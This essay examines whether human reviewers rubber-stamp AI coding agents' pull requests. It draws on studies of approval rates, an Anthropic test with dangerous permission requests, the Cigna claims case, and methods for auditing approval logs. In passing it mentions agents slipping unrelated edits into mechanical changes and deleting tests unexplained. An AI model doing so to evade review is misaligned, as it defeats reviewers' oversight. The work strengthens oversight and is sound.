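To check whether reviewers had become more lenient with all code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human-written ones (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten points higher.

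It therefore seems unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general. But the comparison covers whole groups of reviewers, because only 26 people had reviewed enough of agents' changes in both periods to be compared individually. The fall in the human rate is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues say in their follow-up that the rate has no clear direction.

The two rates could diverge even if reviewers don't change how they review. If teams give routine work to agents and keep the difficult problems for people, the remaining human-written changes will be harder to approve.

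The researchers also checked whether agents' changes had become smaller and therefore easier to review. The median size stayed about the same, so a drop in typical size is not the explanation. The changes could still have become easier to review, because changes of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty.

Agents' code may have improved during 2025, so the researchers tried to separate the effects of a reviewer's experience and the date. They fitted a regression for each reviewer and found that approvals rose with the number of reviews the person had done but not with the date. However, experience and date increase together, and a median of 17 reviews per person is little data for separating their effects.

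Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than one agent's code. But the analysis covers only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and all the agents received updates during 2025, so their code could have improved at the same time.

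### Justified trust, workload or habituation?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. One is justified trust, in which reviewers reasonably ask for less evidence because they have seen an agent get many changes right. Another is workload, in which reviewers feel pressure to approve as their queue grows. The third is habituation, which would raise approvals regardless of the code's quality.

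A team needs to know which explanation applies. Adding reviewers would help if the workload is too high, but not if a reviewer has stopped expecting to find faults. If reviewers approve changes faster because their trust is justified, that may not be a problem.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review than before, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many. Across all reviewers, changes in approvals and comments had a correlation of −0.556, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

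Part of that correlation may arise even if reviewers don't relax, because they naturally write fewer comments when they approve a change than when they find something wrong with it. For example, a reviewer might read every change with the same care, write two comments on each faulty one and approve each sound one without comment. If the share of sound changes rose from 30% to 40%, the reviewer's approval rate would rise by ten percentage points and comments would fall from 1.4 to 1.2 per review.

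The same arithmetic could account for most of the fall in the study. In the first decile, reviews averaged 1.01 inline comments, and 72.1% of them were not approvals. If approvals carried no inline comments, the other reviews averaged 1.40 each. In the last decile, 57.6% of reviews were not approvals, so the same rate would give an average of 0.81 comments across all reviews, close to the observed 0.79.

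Some approvals include comments, so the change in the mix of reviews probably explains less than this. A better test would compare comments on early and late approvals, and separately on early and late reviews that did not approve. If reviewers wrote fewer comments over time in both groups, the change in mix could not be the reason.

The follow-up study also found little sign that reviewers put less effort into their comments over time. Their earliest comments averaged 17.6 words and their latest 17.5, and the researchers found no significant decline in how specific or actionable the comments were. Individual reviewers' comments did change, but in different directions, which is consistent with reviewers moving on to different topics. Steady comments do not rule out habituation, since a reviewer may read some changes properly and approve others without looking.

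### What longer waits can show

Median review latency more than tripled. Because latency includes waiting, this does not show whether reviewers spent more or less time reading.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the longer wait may come from a backlog or from a change in when agents submit their work. They still suggest that reviewers spent less time inspecting code, but the dataset contains no reading times that could confirm this.

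Some of the delay may come from caution rather than overload. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers described putting off AI-generated changes that lacked a clear scope, evidence that they worked or a person responsible for them.

Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between latency and approval (0.08, p about 0.21). If a long queue made people approve more readily, approvals might be more common where latency was high, so this result counts slightly against the workload explanation. However, latency is a poor measure of how busy someone is.

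### Better code and better requests

The study did not measure the quality of the agents' code, which is its most serious gap. If later changes contained fewer faults, reviewers were right to approve more of them and would have had less to comment on. Both papers acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

Reviewers may also have become better at using the agents, a possibility that Yu and colleagues do not discuss. The reviewer of an agent's change is often the person who asked for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied a different sample of GitHub projects and found that, in the average project, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests.

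Someone in that position can learn which tasks suit the agent and how to describe them, so more of the agent's first attempts would be acceptable. As the person gained experience, approvals would rise for agents' changes but not for colleagues' changes, and comments would fall. Yu and colleagues found this pattern, which could occur without any loss of attention. Researchers could test this explanation by separating reviews by the person who requested the change from reviews by others.

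The data are also old for this subject, ending in July 2025, before the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers regarded as large advances in agents' coding ability. If agents now make fewer mistakes, reviewers have more reason to trust them. But reviewers also go longer without finding a fault, and long uneventful stretches produce habituation.

### Changes that nobody reviews

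A reviewer who relaxes completely might merge agents' changes without submitting a review. Yu and colleagues could not detect this, because they studied only reviews that people submitted. In the same dataset, Duma and colleagues found that 84% of agents' pull requests had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026). They point out that a maintainer can inspect a pull request without commenting, so the share that no human looked at is probably lower.

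Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agents' changes became more common. They collected the full histories of 2,860 projects that used agents, up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for human-written changes, which held steady at about 14%. The median time to merge an agent's change also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026.

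Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the trend in *Habituation at the Gate*, but the two studies measured different things. A project can review a larger share of agents' changes even as each experienced reviewer approves them more readily. The study periods also barely overlap, and most of the increase in review came after Yu's data ended.

The improvement depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues counted a review by the developer who had invoked the agent. That developer is a second reviewer if the agent is considered the author. But if the agent is only a tool, the developer is reviewing their own work, and by that measure agents' changes receive less independent review than human-written ones.

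### A company where each reviewer's load doubled

The workload explanation gets more support from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

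By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed near 50%. Silent approvals therefore rose from just over half of the human-reviewed pull requests to roughly 70%.

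The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If repetition had made reviewers less attentive, they would probably have commented on fewer. It seems more likely that they had a fixed amount of time for detailed review and approved the extra pull requests without comment. They may still have read some of those carefully.

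Part of the fall in human review also came from company policy rather than from reviewers relaxing. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and no longer required a human to review them.

Reviewers were not noticeably easier on AI-generated code than on other code. The researchers compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, human reviewers were about as likely to review the AI-labelled pull requests as the others, but wrote about 9% more comments on them, and the time from first review to merge was about 20% longer. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label.

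Reverts declined slightly as a share of pull requests even as review became thinner, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The decline does not show that human reviewers were right to approve the changes, because the AI reviewers may have caught the faults and not every fault leads to a revert. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and pushed unusually hard for their use, so other companies may see less change.

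*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in open-source projects that develop AI software, where human reviewers wrote about 50% fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024. This rate fell about as much for pull requests with no trace of AI as for those with one, so growing trust in agents is unlikely to be the main cause. However, some pull requests without a trace probably also contained AI-generated code. Longer changes also lower the rate, even if reviewers write as many comments on each change.

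### What reviewers say

In surveys from 2026, reviewers describe AI-generated changes as hard to approve and too numerous to read closely. Of the 225 people who answered an open question from Rahman and colleagues about approving AI-authored changes, 158 (70%) described it as harder than approving human-written ones. But Rahman and colleagues had asked what made it more difficult, which invited that answer, so the responses are better evidence of what difficulties reviewers have than of how many reviewers have them.

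The most common difficulty, which 64 of the 158 mentioned, was that AI-generated changes can miss the project's context, such as its architecture or undocumented rules. Another 42 mentioned the size or volume of the changes. With practice, a reviewer could get faster at checking a single function but still need as long as before to work out whether it fits the rest of the system.

Rahman and colleagues also compared respondents by how many AI-authored changes they had reviewed. Those who had reviewed more had a slightly smaller gap between their trust in human and AI authors, but the correlation was very weak (−0.13, p=0.05), and the difference between experience groups was not significant. If repetition greatly reduced people's caution, one might expect a clearer pattern, but a questionnaire can only detect changes that people notice in themselves.

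Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, mostly in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Those who agreed were not necessarily skipping reviews, since some may read everything carefully and fall behind. In the same survey, 105 of 202 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code.

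These answers are compatible with the rising approval rates. A reviewer can find AI-generated changes difficult and distrust them at first, but still approve more of them because the queue is long or the code has improved. The survey samples also differ from the 400 reviewers. Rahman and colleagues recruited some people from projects in the AIDev dataset and others through LinkedIn and unrelated projects, while Wu and colleagues found many of theirs through social media, so neither sample represents developers in general.

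### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents also ask for approval while they work, for example before running a command or changing a file. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day, which makes them useful for studying habituation. They are not approval gates in the sense used here, because granting one does not accept a change into the codebase.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the requested commands are probably safe, and a careful person would approve those too, so the 97% does not by itself show carelessness. A plan also gives a user more to disagree with than a single command.

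Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers who worked with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

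This comes closer to measuring habituation than anything in the pull-request data. Every tester should have rejected the command, so better code or better requests to the agent cannot explain why fewer did so later. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Most were not checking carefully to begin with, and repetition seems to have made this worse.

Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it did not, the people who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking through faster.

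Applying the 5% to pull requests would be a mistake. A permission request interrupts another task and usually concerns one command, while a pull request arrives as a separate piece of work with a diff to read. Developers also seem to treat the two differently. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that chance could easily produce (p=0.38). A developer may therefore read pull requests carefully but click through permission requests, and could let a dangerous command run.

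## Which traces of a rubber stamp appear in a log?

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software checked whether each patient's diagnosis was one the company accepted for the test or treatment, and doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatched claims in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds.

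The figures came from Cigna's own spreadsheets, which listed how many of these cases each doctor handled. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each. Nobody can open a patient's file, read it and reach a decision in 1.2 seconds, so the times alone were strong evidence that the doctors had not read the files.

Cigna (2023) replied that it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it paid most of the claims automatically, and that the rejections made up less than 1% of its claims. It did not dispute the 1.2-second figure, but whether a doctor had to read each file remained in dispute. The same question arises with code, because a very fast approval suggests a rubber stamp only if the team expected the reviewer to read the change.

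ProPublica later reported that a US House committee had asked Cigna for documents and that two organisations that accredit health insurers had opened investigations. Patients also sued, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed. Cigna had argued that it met the health plans' requirements because its doctors used the software. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge did not accept that software could decide claims "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

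That ruling did not settle whether Cigna had broken the law. By August 2026 the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a court filing *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients asked in October to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

Timing records can also lead reviewers to rush. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a doctor who said her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. Cigna's dashboards listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment. The company called this an average, but the doctor and others told ProPublica that it was the longest they were supposed to take.

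Cigna recorded how long each case took. On most code platforms, an auditor has to use other timestamps to work out the longest a review could have taken. This maximum can show that a reviewer approved a change too quickly to have read it, but not that a slower reviewer was careful. Other traces, such as a lack of comments or a long run of approvals, are weak evidence on their own.

### Calculating the maximum reading time

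The maximum reading time is the time of the approval minus the latest of these three moments:

- the final push, because nobody can read a version before it exists;
- the moment the change was ready for review, usually when its author removed its draft status;
- the reviewer's previous logged action, such as a comment on another change, because the reviewer was busy with something else until then.

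Suppose an AI agent pushes the final version of a change at 14:02:10, and the developer who requested it marks it as ready at 14:05:00. The reviewer approves a different change at 14:07:20 and this one at 14:08:55. The last event before this approval was the other approval at 14:07:20, so the reviewer had at most 95 seconds to read the change.

To read all 420 changed lines in 95 seconds, the reviewer would have had to read at least 15,900 lines an hour (420 ÷ 95 × 3,600). The Cisco study's team doubted that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was looking at the code. At 1,000 lines an hour, this change would take about 25 minutes.

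The reviewer could have opened the change at 14:03, read part of it, approved the other change and then come back. Counting from the final push allows for this and gives 405 seconds, or at least 3,700 lines an hour, which is still too fast for reading. An auditor should report both figures, because reviewers can read drafts and switch between two changes but can't read the final version before the push.

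In the hotfix example, the colleague's maximum of eight minutes assumes that he logged no other action after the final push. The engineer's request at 02:11 does not lower that maximum, because he could have opened the pull request before she asked for his review.

An audit of a whole log might go as follows:

1. Collect every approval in the period, along with the versions, comments, test results and merge of each change. Remove approvals by AI agents.
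2. Match each approval to the version that the reviewer approved. If someone pushed another version afterwards and merged it without a new approval, record that nobody approved the final code.
3. Count the lines the reviewer had to read. Leave out files that a program generated and code that someone only moved.
4. Calculate the maximum reading time, and divide the number of lines by it to get the minimum speed.
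5. Note any other traces, such as an approval before the tests finished.
6. Look for an innocent explanation in the pull request, the team's chat and the incident record, and ask the reviewer about approvals that still look too fast.

On GitHub, an auditor has to get the time of the final push from outside the audit log's pull-request events. A commit's timestamp is a poor substitute because it shows when someone saved the work, which may be hours before the push. Using it would make the reviewer appear to have had more time than they did.

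### Why a long interval proves nothing

The interval before an approval limits how long the reviewer can have spent reading, so a short one, such as 95 seconds, is evidence against a careful review. A long interval is not evidence of a careful review, because a reviewer who had 16 hours may have read for an hour, glanced at the change for ten seconds or never opened it. An audit that finds 40 impossibly fast approvals among 1,000 therefore does not show that people read the other 960 changes.

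Long intervals often consist mostly of waiting. In *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined about half a million reviews on Gerrit and Phabricator and found delays both before the first response and between acceptance and merging. In the Phabricator projects, where someone has to start the merge by hand, they estimated that cutting the wait after acceptance could speed up the process by 29% to 63%. An auditor who measured up to the merge instead of the approval would count that wait as possible reading time.

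Reviewers can also easily produce long intervals on purpose. A reviewer who knows that the audit flags approvals made in under two minutes can wait three minutes before approving, without reading any more of the code.

The measure also flags far more approvals from busy reviewers than from quiet ones, even if both approve changes without reading them. A reviewer who logs 60 actions over an eight-hour day averages eight minutes between them, while one who logs five averages more than an hour and a half. Ranking reviewers by their number of fast approvals would therefore partly rank them by how often they comment and approve.

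### Real reviews that look too fast

Reviewers often read most of a change before its final version exists. A reviewer may spend an hour on the first version of a 600-line change and leave six comments. If the agent then corrects eight lines and the reviewer approves 40 seconds later, the reviewer would need to read only those eight lines in that time, a speed of 720 lines an hour. Counting all 600 lines would give 54,000 lines an hour. When the log shows comments on an earlier version, an auditor should count only the lines that changed afterwards.

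Joint work is harder to recognise. If the colleague in the hotfix example had worked on the fix by phone, the log would contain nothing from him before the approval. An incident channel or a record of the call may show that he was involved.

A reviewer may also download the change and read it in a code editor, or read several changes over an hour and then approve them all within a minute. In the second case, each approval after the first seems to follow almost no reading time, because the time is measured from the previous approval. An auditor should treat such a group as a single block. If a reviewer approves eight changes totaling 640 lines, and the last action before the group was 90 minutes earlier, the minimum reading speed for the block is about 430 lines an hour, provided all eight changes were available throughout.

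Some changes need little reading for their size. Renaming a function can alter hundreds of lines in the same way, and undoing yesterday's change restores code that people have already reviewed. An automated search can find many of these changes, but a person still has to check that they contain nothing else, because AI agents can mix an unrelated edit into a mechanical change and a hurried reviewer could easily miss it.

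### Other traces in the log

Some reviewers approve a change before its tests finish, so they cannot have taken the results into account. This can be sensible if the platform blocks the merge until every test passes, because the reviewer can judge the design and leave the behaviour to the tests. Early approval is more worrying when someone merged the change before the tests finished or after one had failed. An auditor has to use the test results for the version that the reviewer approved, since the tests on an earlier version may have finished long before.

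Approval without a comment is weak evidence of a rubber stamp because it is so common. At the company whose engineers had to double their output, reviewers eventually approved about 70% of human-reviewed pull requests this way, so flagging them all would help an auditor very little. Kudrjavets and colleagues found that small changes, and changes by people with many accepted contributions, were more likely to be accepted without another round. A careful reviewer might have nothing to add to such changes.

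An approval without questions is stronger evidence of a rubber stamp when the change gave the reviewer something to ask about. Suppose an AI agent adds 900 lines to the payment system, deletes a test without explaining why, and gets an approval with no questions. A reviewer who noticed the missing test would probably have asked about it, though they might have done so in a meeting or a private message that the log doesn't include.

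A burst is a group of approvals made close together. Someone who approves 12 changes in six minutes spends an average of 30 seconds on each, unless they read them earlier. Bursts are common after a holiday or at the end of a sprint, a short planning period that many teams use. An auditor should check whether the reviewer had free time before the burst to read the changes.

Long runs of approvals are the hardest trace to judge by eye, because a run that looks suspicious can arise by chance in a long record. If a reviewer approves 90% of changes and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of approving any given 30 in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%. But such a run could begin at many points in the record, so the chance of at least one run of 30 is about 58% in 200 decisions and about 90% in 500.

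The result also depends heavily on the normal approval rate. A reviewer who approves 97% of changes has a 40% chance of approving any given 30 in a row, so such a run is unremarkable. This calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, which real ones are not. A team might spend a month on simple updates to outside packages, and its reviewers might be right to approve all of them.

Yu and colleagues recommend "streak audits", in which a second person inspects changes from a reviewer's long run of approvals. In their data, five of the 400 reviewers approved in every review they submitted, and 52 never approved. An auditor should count only the final decision on each change, because comment-only reviews interrupt a run. Otherwise, a reviewer who always comments before approving will never have a run, even if they approve every change.

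Quick approvals, bursts of approvals and missing comments often have the same cause, so counting them as separate evidence of a rubber stamp can exaggerate the case. For example, a reviewer clearing a backlog may produce all three in one afternoon. None of them proves that a change contains a fault, and in human-written code such traces predicted later defects only weakly.

### Comparing a reviewer's nights with their days

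An auditor who suspects that reviewers rush approvals at night should compare each reviewer's night-time record with their own daytime record. This accounts for differences between reviewers in workload, experience, reading speed and working style.

The timestamps need converting to local time before the comparison. Many systems store them in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the global time standard. An approval at 01:30 UTC in July is at 18:30 the previous day in San Francisco and 10:30 in Tokyo. Travel and daylight saving changes can cause smaller errors.

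The changes should also match in size and urgency, because a ten-line hotfix takes less time to read than a 300-line feature.

Suppose a reviewer approves 30 of 600 comparable daytime changes (5%) and six of 40 night-time changes (15%) faster than the team's threshold. If the true rate at night were also 5%, six or more fast approvals would occur about 1.4% of the time. That is a reason to look at those six changes, but it does not show why the reviewer was faster. The evidence would also be much weaker with one fewer fast approval at night.

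A reviewer's own record is a poor baseline for detecting rushed approvals if they have never read carefully. Their night-time approvals will look normal because their daytime ones are just as fast. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, most people approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so checking only for reviewers becoming less careful would have missed most of the problem.

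Hospitals have the same difficulty with alert fatigue, in which doctors dismiss computer warnings because they see too many, or too many irrelevant ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found a method for measuring alert fatigue in only one. They recommend looking for a significant, lasting fall from an established baseline in appropriate responses, which can include dismissing a warning. For code, the equivalent would be a lasting fall in correct decisions, which an admission log cannot measure without some other check on the code.

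Ray and colleagues also point out that doctors who override every type of warning at a similar rate are more likely to have alert fatigue than doctors who override some types more than others. An auditor can apply the same reasoning to approvals. If a reviewer approves both a documentation change and payment code after 40 seconds, whatever their length, the auditor should look more closely at that reviewer's approvals. Spending 40 seconds on the documentation and 20 minutes on the payment code would show that the reviewer distinguishes between them.

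### Where should the threshold be?

Researchers in educational testing have studied a similar problem in students who answer questions without trying, particularly on tests whose results matter little to them. Rios and Deng (2021) describe rapid guessing as answering too quickly to have read the question fully, solved it and chosen an answer. Maximum reading time follows the same logic, but a testing computer records when a question appeared on the screen, while a code platform usually doesn't record when a reviewer opened a change.

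Test researchers set their time limits in several ways, and not all of them suit code review.

| Method in testing | Equivalent in code review | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how long the question takes to read | Divide the changed lines by the fastest plausible reading speed | A short change may need much more time than its length suggests |
| Use the same number of seconds for every question | Flag every approval under, say, 20 seconds | Misses large changes that someone approves after a minute |
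| Take 10% or 20% of the average answer time | Take 10% or 20% of the average interval before approval | Most of the interval is waiting |
| Find the gap between a cluster of fast answers and a cluster of slow ones | Look for a similar gap in the intervals before approval | Waiting can create clusters of its own, such as approvals the next morning |
| Find the speed at which answers are no better than chance | Find the speed at which reviewers stop catching faults | Requires changes with known faults |

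A team that copies the share-of-average method can end up flagging careful reviews. If the average interval is five hours, a 10% threshold is 30 minutes, and the audit would flag a reviewer who spent 25 careful minutes on a 50-line change.

Calculating a limit from the length of the change works better with an ordinary log. If the fastest plausible reading speed is 40 lines a minute, or 2,400 an hour, with no pauses to think or look anything up, the 420-line change would take at least ten and a half minutes. This limit is deliberately more generous than the Cisco limit. A team could treat approvals above 2,400 lines an hour as too fast to include a full reading, and those between 1,000 and 2,400 as worth checking if other traces are present.

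Very short changes also need a fixed minimum review time. At 2,400 lines an hour, a reviewer could approve a two-line change after three seconds, barely enough time to open the page. A minimum of 20 seconds would catch that. The Cisco study recommended five minutes for any change as advice on reviewing well, but using that as a threshold would flag many people who had read a spelling correction properly.

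Any time threshold will misclassify some approvals. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, tested five methods on simulated answers. They describe some errors as inevitable because the response times of people who are trying overlap with those of people who are not. Researchers have not agreed on which method to use when. A team that raises its threshold will flag more empty approvals but also more real ones.

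Hospital computers are a closer parallel, because doctors can dismiss many warnings with one click. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure for evaluating the warnings that interrupt people as they prescribe medicines. Alert dwell time is how long a warning stays on the screen before the doctor closes it.

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured how long staff took to respond to 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. For hospital inpatients, staff closed 26% of the alerts in under two seconds and 67% in under three. Elias and colleagues thought habit probably explained many of the responses under two seconds, but they could not rule out that people who took less than three seconds had recognised a familiar message and made a decision.

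Duke introduced one new alert during the study, about patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Staff had to acknowledge the reading and choose or type an explanation. They took a median of ten seconds in each of the first two months and six seconds from the third month on. They may have stopped reading carefully, or learned where everything was on the screen. A software team that adopts a new review tool will probably see a similar drop, so a time threshold set in the first weeks may be too high later.

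Staff spent a median of 5.2 seconds on alerts about patient safety and 2.6 seconds on the other types. They may have paid more attention when it mattered. Safety alerts were also rarer, harder to interpret and more likely to require typing or a changed order, so part of the extra time may have gone on responding rather than reading. Similarly, a careful code reviewer spends time writing comments as well as reading the code.

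Elias and colleagues did not link dwell time to better treatment, so their results do not establish a safe minimum. The alerts with short dwell times were also brief messages. Two seconds may be enough to recognise a brief message, but not to review even a short piece of unfamiliar code.

### Recording what reviewers look at

A company that controls its own review tool can log which files a reviewer opens. An auditor can then find approvals by people who opened only three of a change's twelve files, or none. This is stronger evidence than a lack of comments, and unlike maximum reading time, it can expose a rubber stamp even when the approval came after a long wait. The log doesn't record files read in a code editor, however. Some tools also show every changed file on one long page, so a record that the reviewer opened the page doesn't show how far they scrolled.

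Meta measures "eyeball time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. If reviews finish sooner but eyeball time stays the same, changes are probably spending less time waiting for review. If eyeball time also falls, reviewers may be reading less, although smaller changes could have the same effect.

The time a review page stays open can reveal small differences across a large group, as it did in Meta's trial of AI-written patches, but it is less reliable for a single approval. A reviewer can leave the page open while making coffee, and one who already knows the code may need only a minute. In their study of hospital alerts, Elias and colleagues excluded any that stayed open for more than ten minutes, since the person might have left to do something else.

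Researchers can measure reading time more accurately in experiments. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), 28 developers and students reviewed changes on a virtual machine, a simulated computer they could run anywhere. The researchers recorded the screen throughout and excluded periods of inactivity from the total time. Few employees would accept such recording at work. It would also change what the audit measured, because people may read more carefully than usual when they know they are being recorded.

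### Five approvals, scored

A simple score can help an auditor decide which approvals to examine first. In the table below, an approval gets two points if the minimum speed is above 2,400 lines an hour, and one point if it is between 1,000 and 2,400. It gets another point for each of these traces: the reviewer approved before the tests finished, approved at least three changes within ten minutes, or made no comment on any version. The points are based on judgement, not a study, and each team would have to adjust them to its own log. A low score means the log contains little evidence of a rubber stamp, but the reviewer may still not have read the code.

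| Approval | Lines to read | Maximum reading time | Minimum speed (lines per hour) | Other traces | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon change by an AI agent | 420 | 95 seconds | 15,900 | Burst, no comment | 4 | Too fast for a full reading of the final version; check for earlier reading or joint work |
| Small feature | 60 | 3 minutes | 1,200 | Approved before the tests finished | 2 | Borderline, since the reviewer asked a question; check whether the merge waited for the tests |
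| The 02:13 hotfix | 14 | 8 minutes | 105 | No comment | 1 | Undecided; he had time to read it but may not have opened it |
| Large change left overnight | 900 | 16 hours | 56 | No comment | 1 | Undecided; the reviewer may have spent the whole interval away from work |
| Second version of a 600-line change | 8 new lines | 40 seconds | 720 | None; six comments on the first version | 0 | Probably a real review, most of it before the final push |

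## How can an audit test whether flagged approvals were empty?

An audit can re-review approved changes, plant known faults, compare two independent reviews, or track changes after they are merged. These tests measure different things, and none can prove that a reviewer approved a particular change without reading it. No study cited here has validated log flags on approvals of AI-generated code. A team that acts on untested flags risks accusing careful reviewers, because even a fairly accurate flag raises many false alarms.

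### How many flags are false alarms?

Suppose reviewers give 1,000 approvals, and 10% of them are empty, or rubber stamps. A flag, such as an implausibly high reading speed, marks 80% of the empty approvals and 10% of the real reviews. It therefore marks 80 of the 100 empty approvals and 90 of the 900 real reviews. Of the 170 flagged approvals, 80 (47%) are empty and 90 (53%) are real reviews.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all approvals that are empty. The table shows the same flag applied to 1,000 approvals in five teams.

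| Base rate | Empty approvals flagged | Real reviews flagged | Share of flagged approvals that are empty | Share of unflagged approvals that are empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |

In the most careful team, six out of seven flags are wrong. In the least careful team, most flags are right, but nearly one in five unflagged approvals is also empty.

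A stricter flag produces fewer false alarms but misses more empty approvals. If 10% of approvals were empty, and the flag marked 40% of those and only 1% of real reviews, 82% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 60% of the empty approvals. A strict flag is better suited to raising the matter with a named reviewer, while a looser one is good enough for choosing which changes to read again.

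Meta uses a similar flag to find risky changes rather than empty approvals. In an example from Adams and colleagues, Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause a production incident. They do not publish the incident rate, but if one change in 1,000 caused an incident, 0.6% of the flagged changes would. Such a flag helps a company decide where to look, even if nearly every change it marks is harmless.

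The 80% and 10% in the example are invented, and a team has to measure its own rates. That requires checking unflagged approvals too, because flagged ones alone don't show how many empty approvals the flag missed.

### Reviewing the changes again, blind

In a blind re-review, the auditor mixes random samples of flagged and unflagged approvals and gives them to an experienced reviewer who does not know which were flagged. The re-reviewer sees the code as it stood at approval, but not the first reviewer's name, comments or timing, nor any later fixes. They record whether they would have refused the change, and why. The auditor matches the answers to the flags only after the re-reviewer has finished.

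Suppose the re-reviewer would have refused 24 of 100 flagged changes and 10 of 100 unflagged ones. The difference is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 24), so faulty changes are probably more common among the flagged approvals. But if the flag marks 17% of all approvals, as in the first example, about two thirds of the faulty changes are unflagged, and a team that re-read only flagged changes would miss them.

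The two samples should contain changes of similar size. A flag based on reading speed tends to pick out long changes, which can contain more faults, so it could appear to detect empty approvals even if every reviewer had read everything.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) shows how to keep such judgements blind. The study examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Two people judged whether each comment raised a real concern, without seeing who wrote it or whether the writer was a person or an AI. The researchers added the identities only after the judgements were final. The judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.918, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less (0.63) on whether an unclear comment was about the instruction file at all.

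By this method, 18.9% of the human comments were bare approvals, such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The judges worked from the text alone, so the figure measures how often reviewers wrote nothing of substance and can't establish whether they read the code. An audit that has code re-reviewed also has to hide the original comments from the new reviewer, because they would reveal how much care the first reviewer took.

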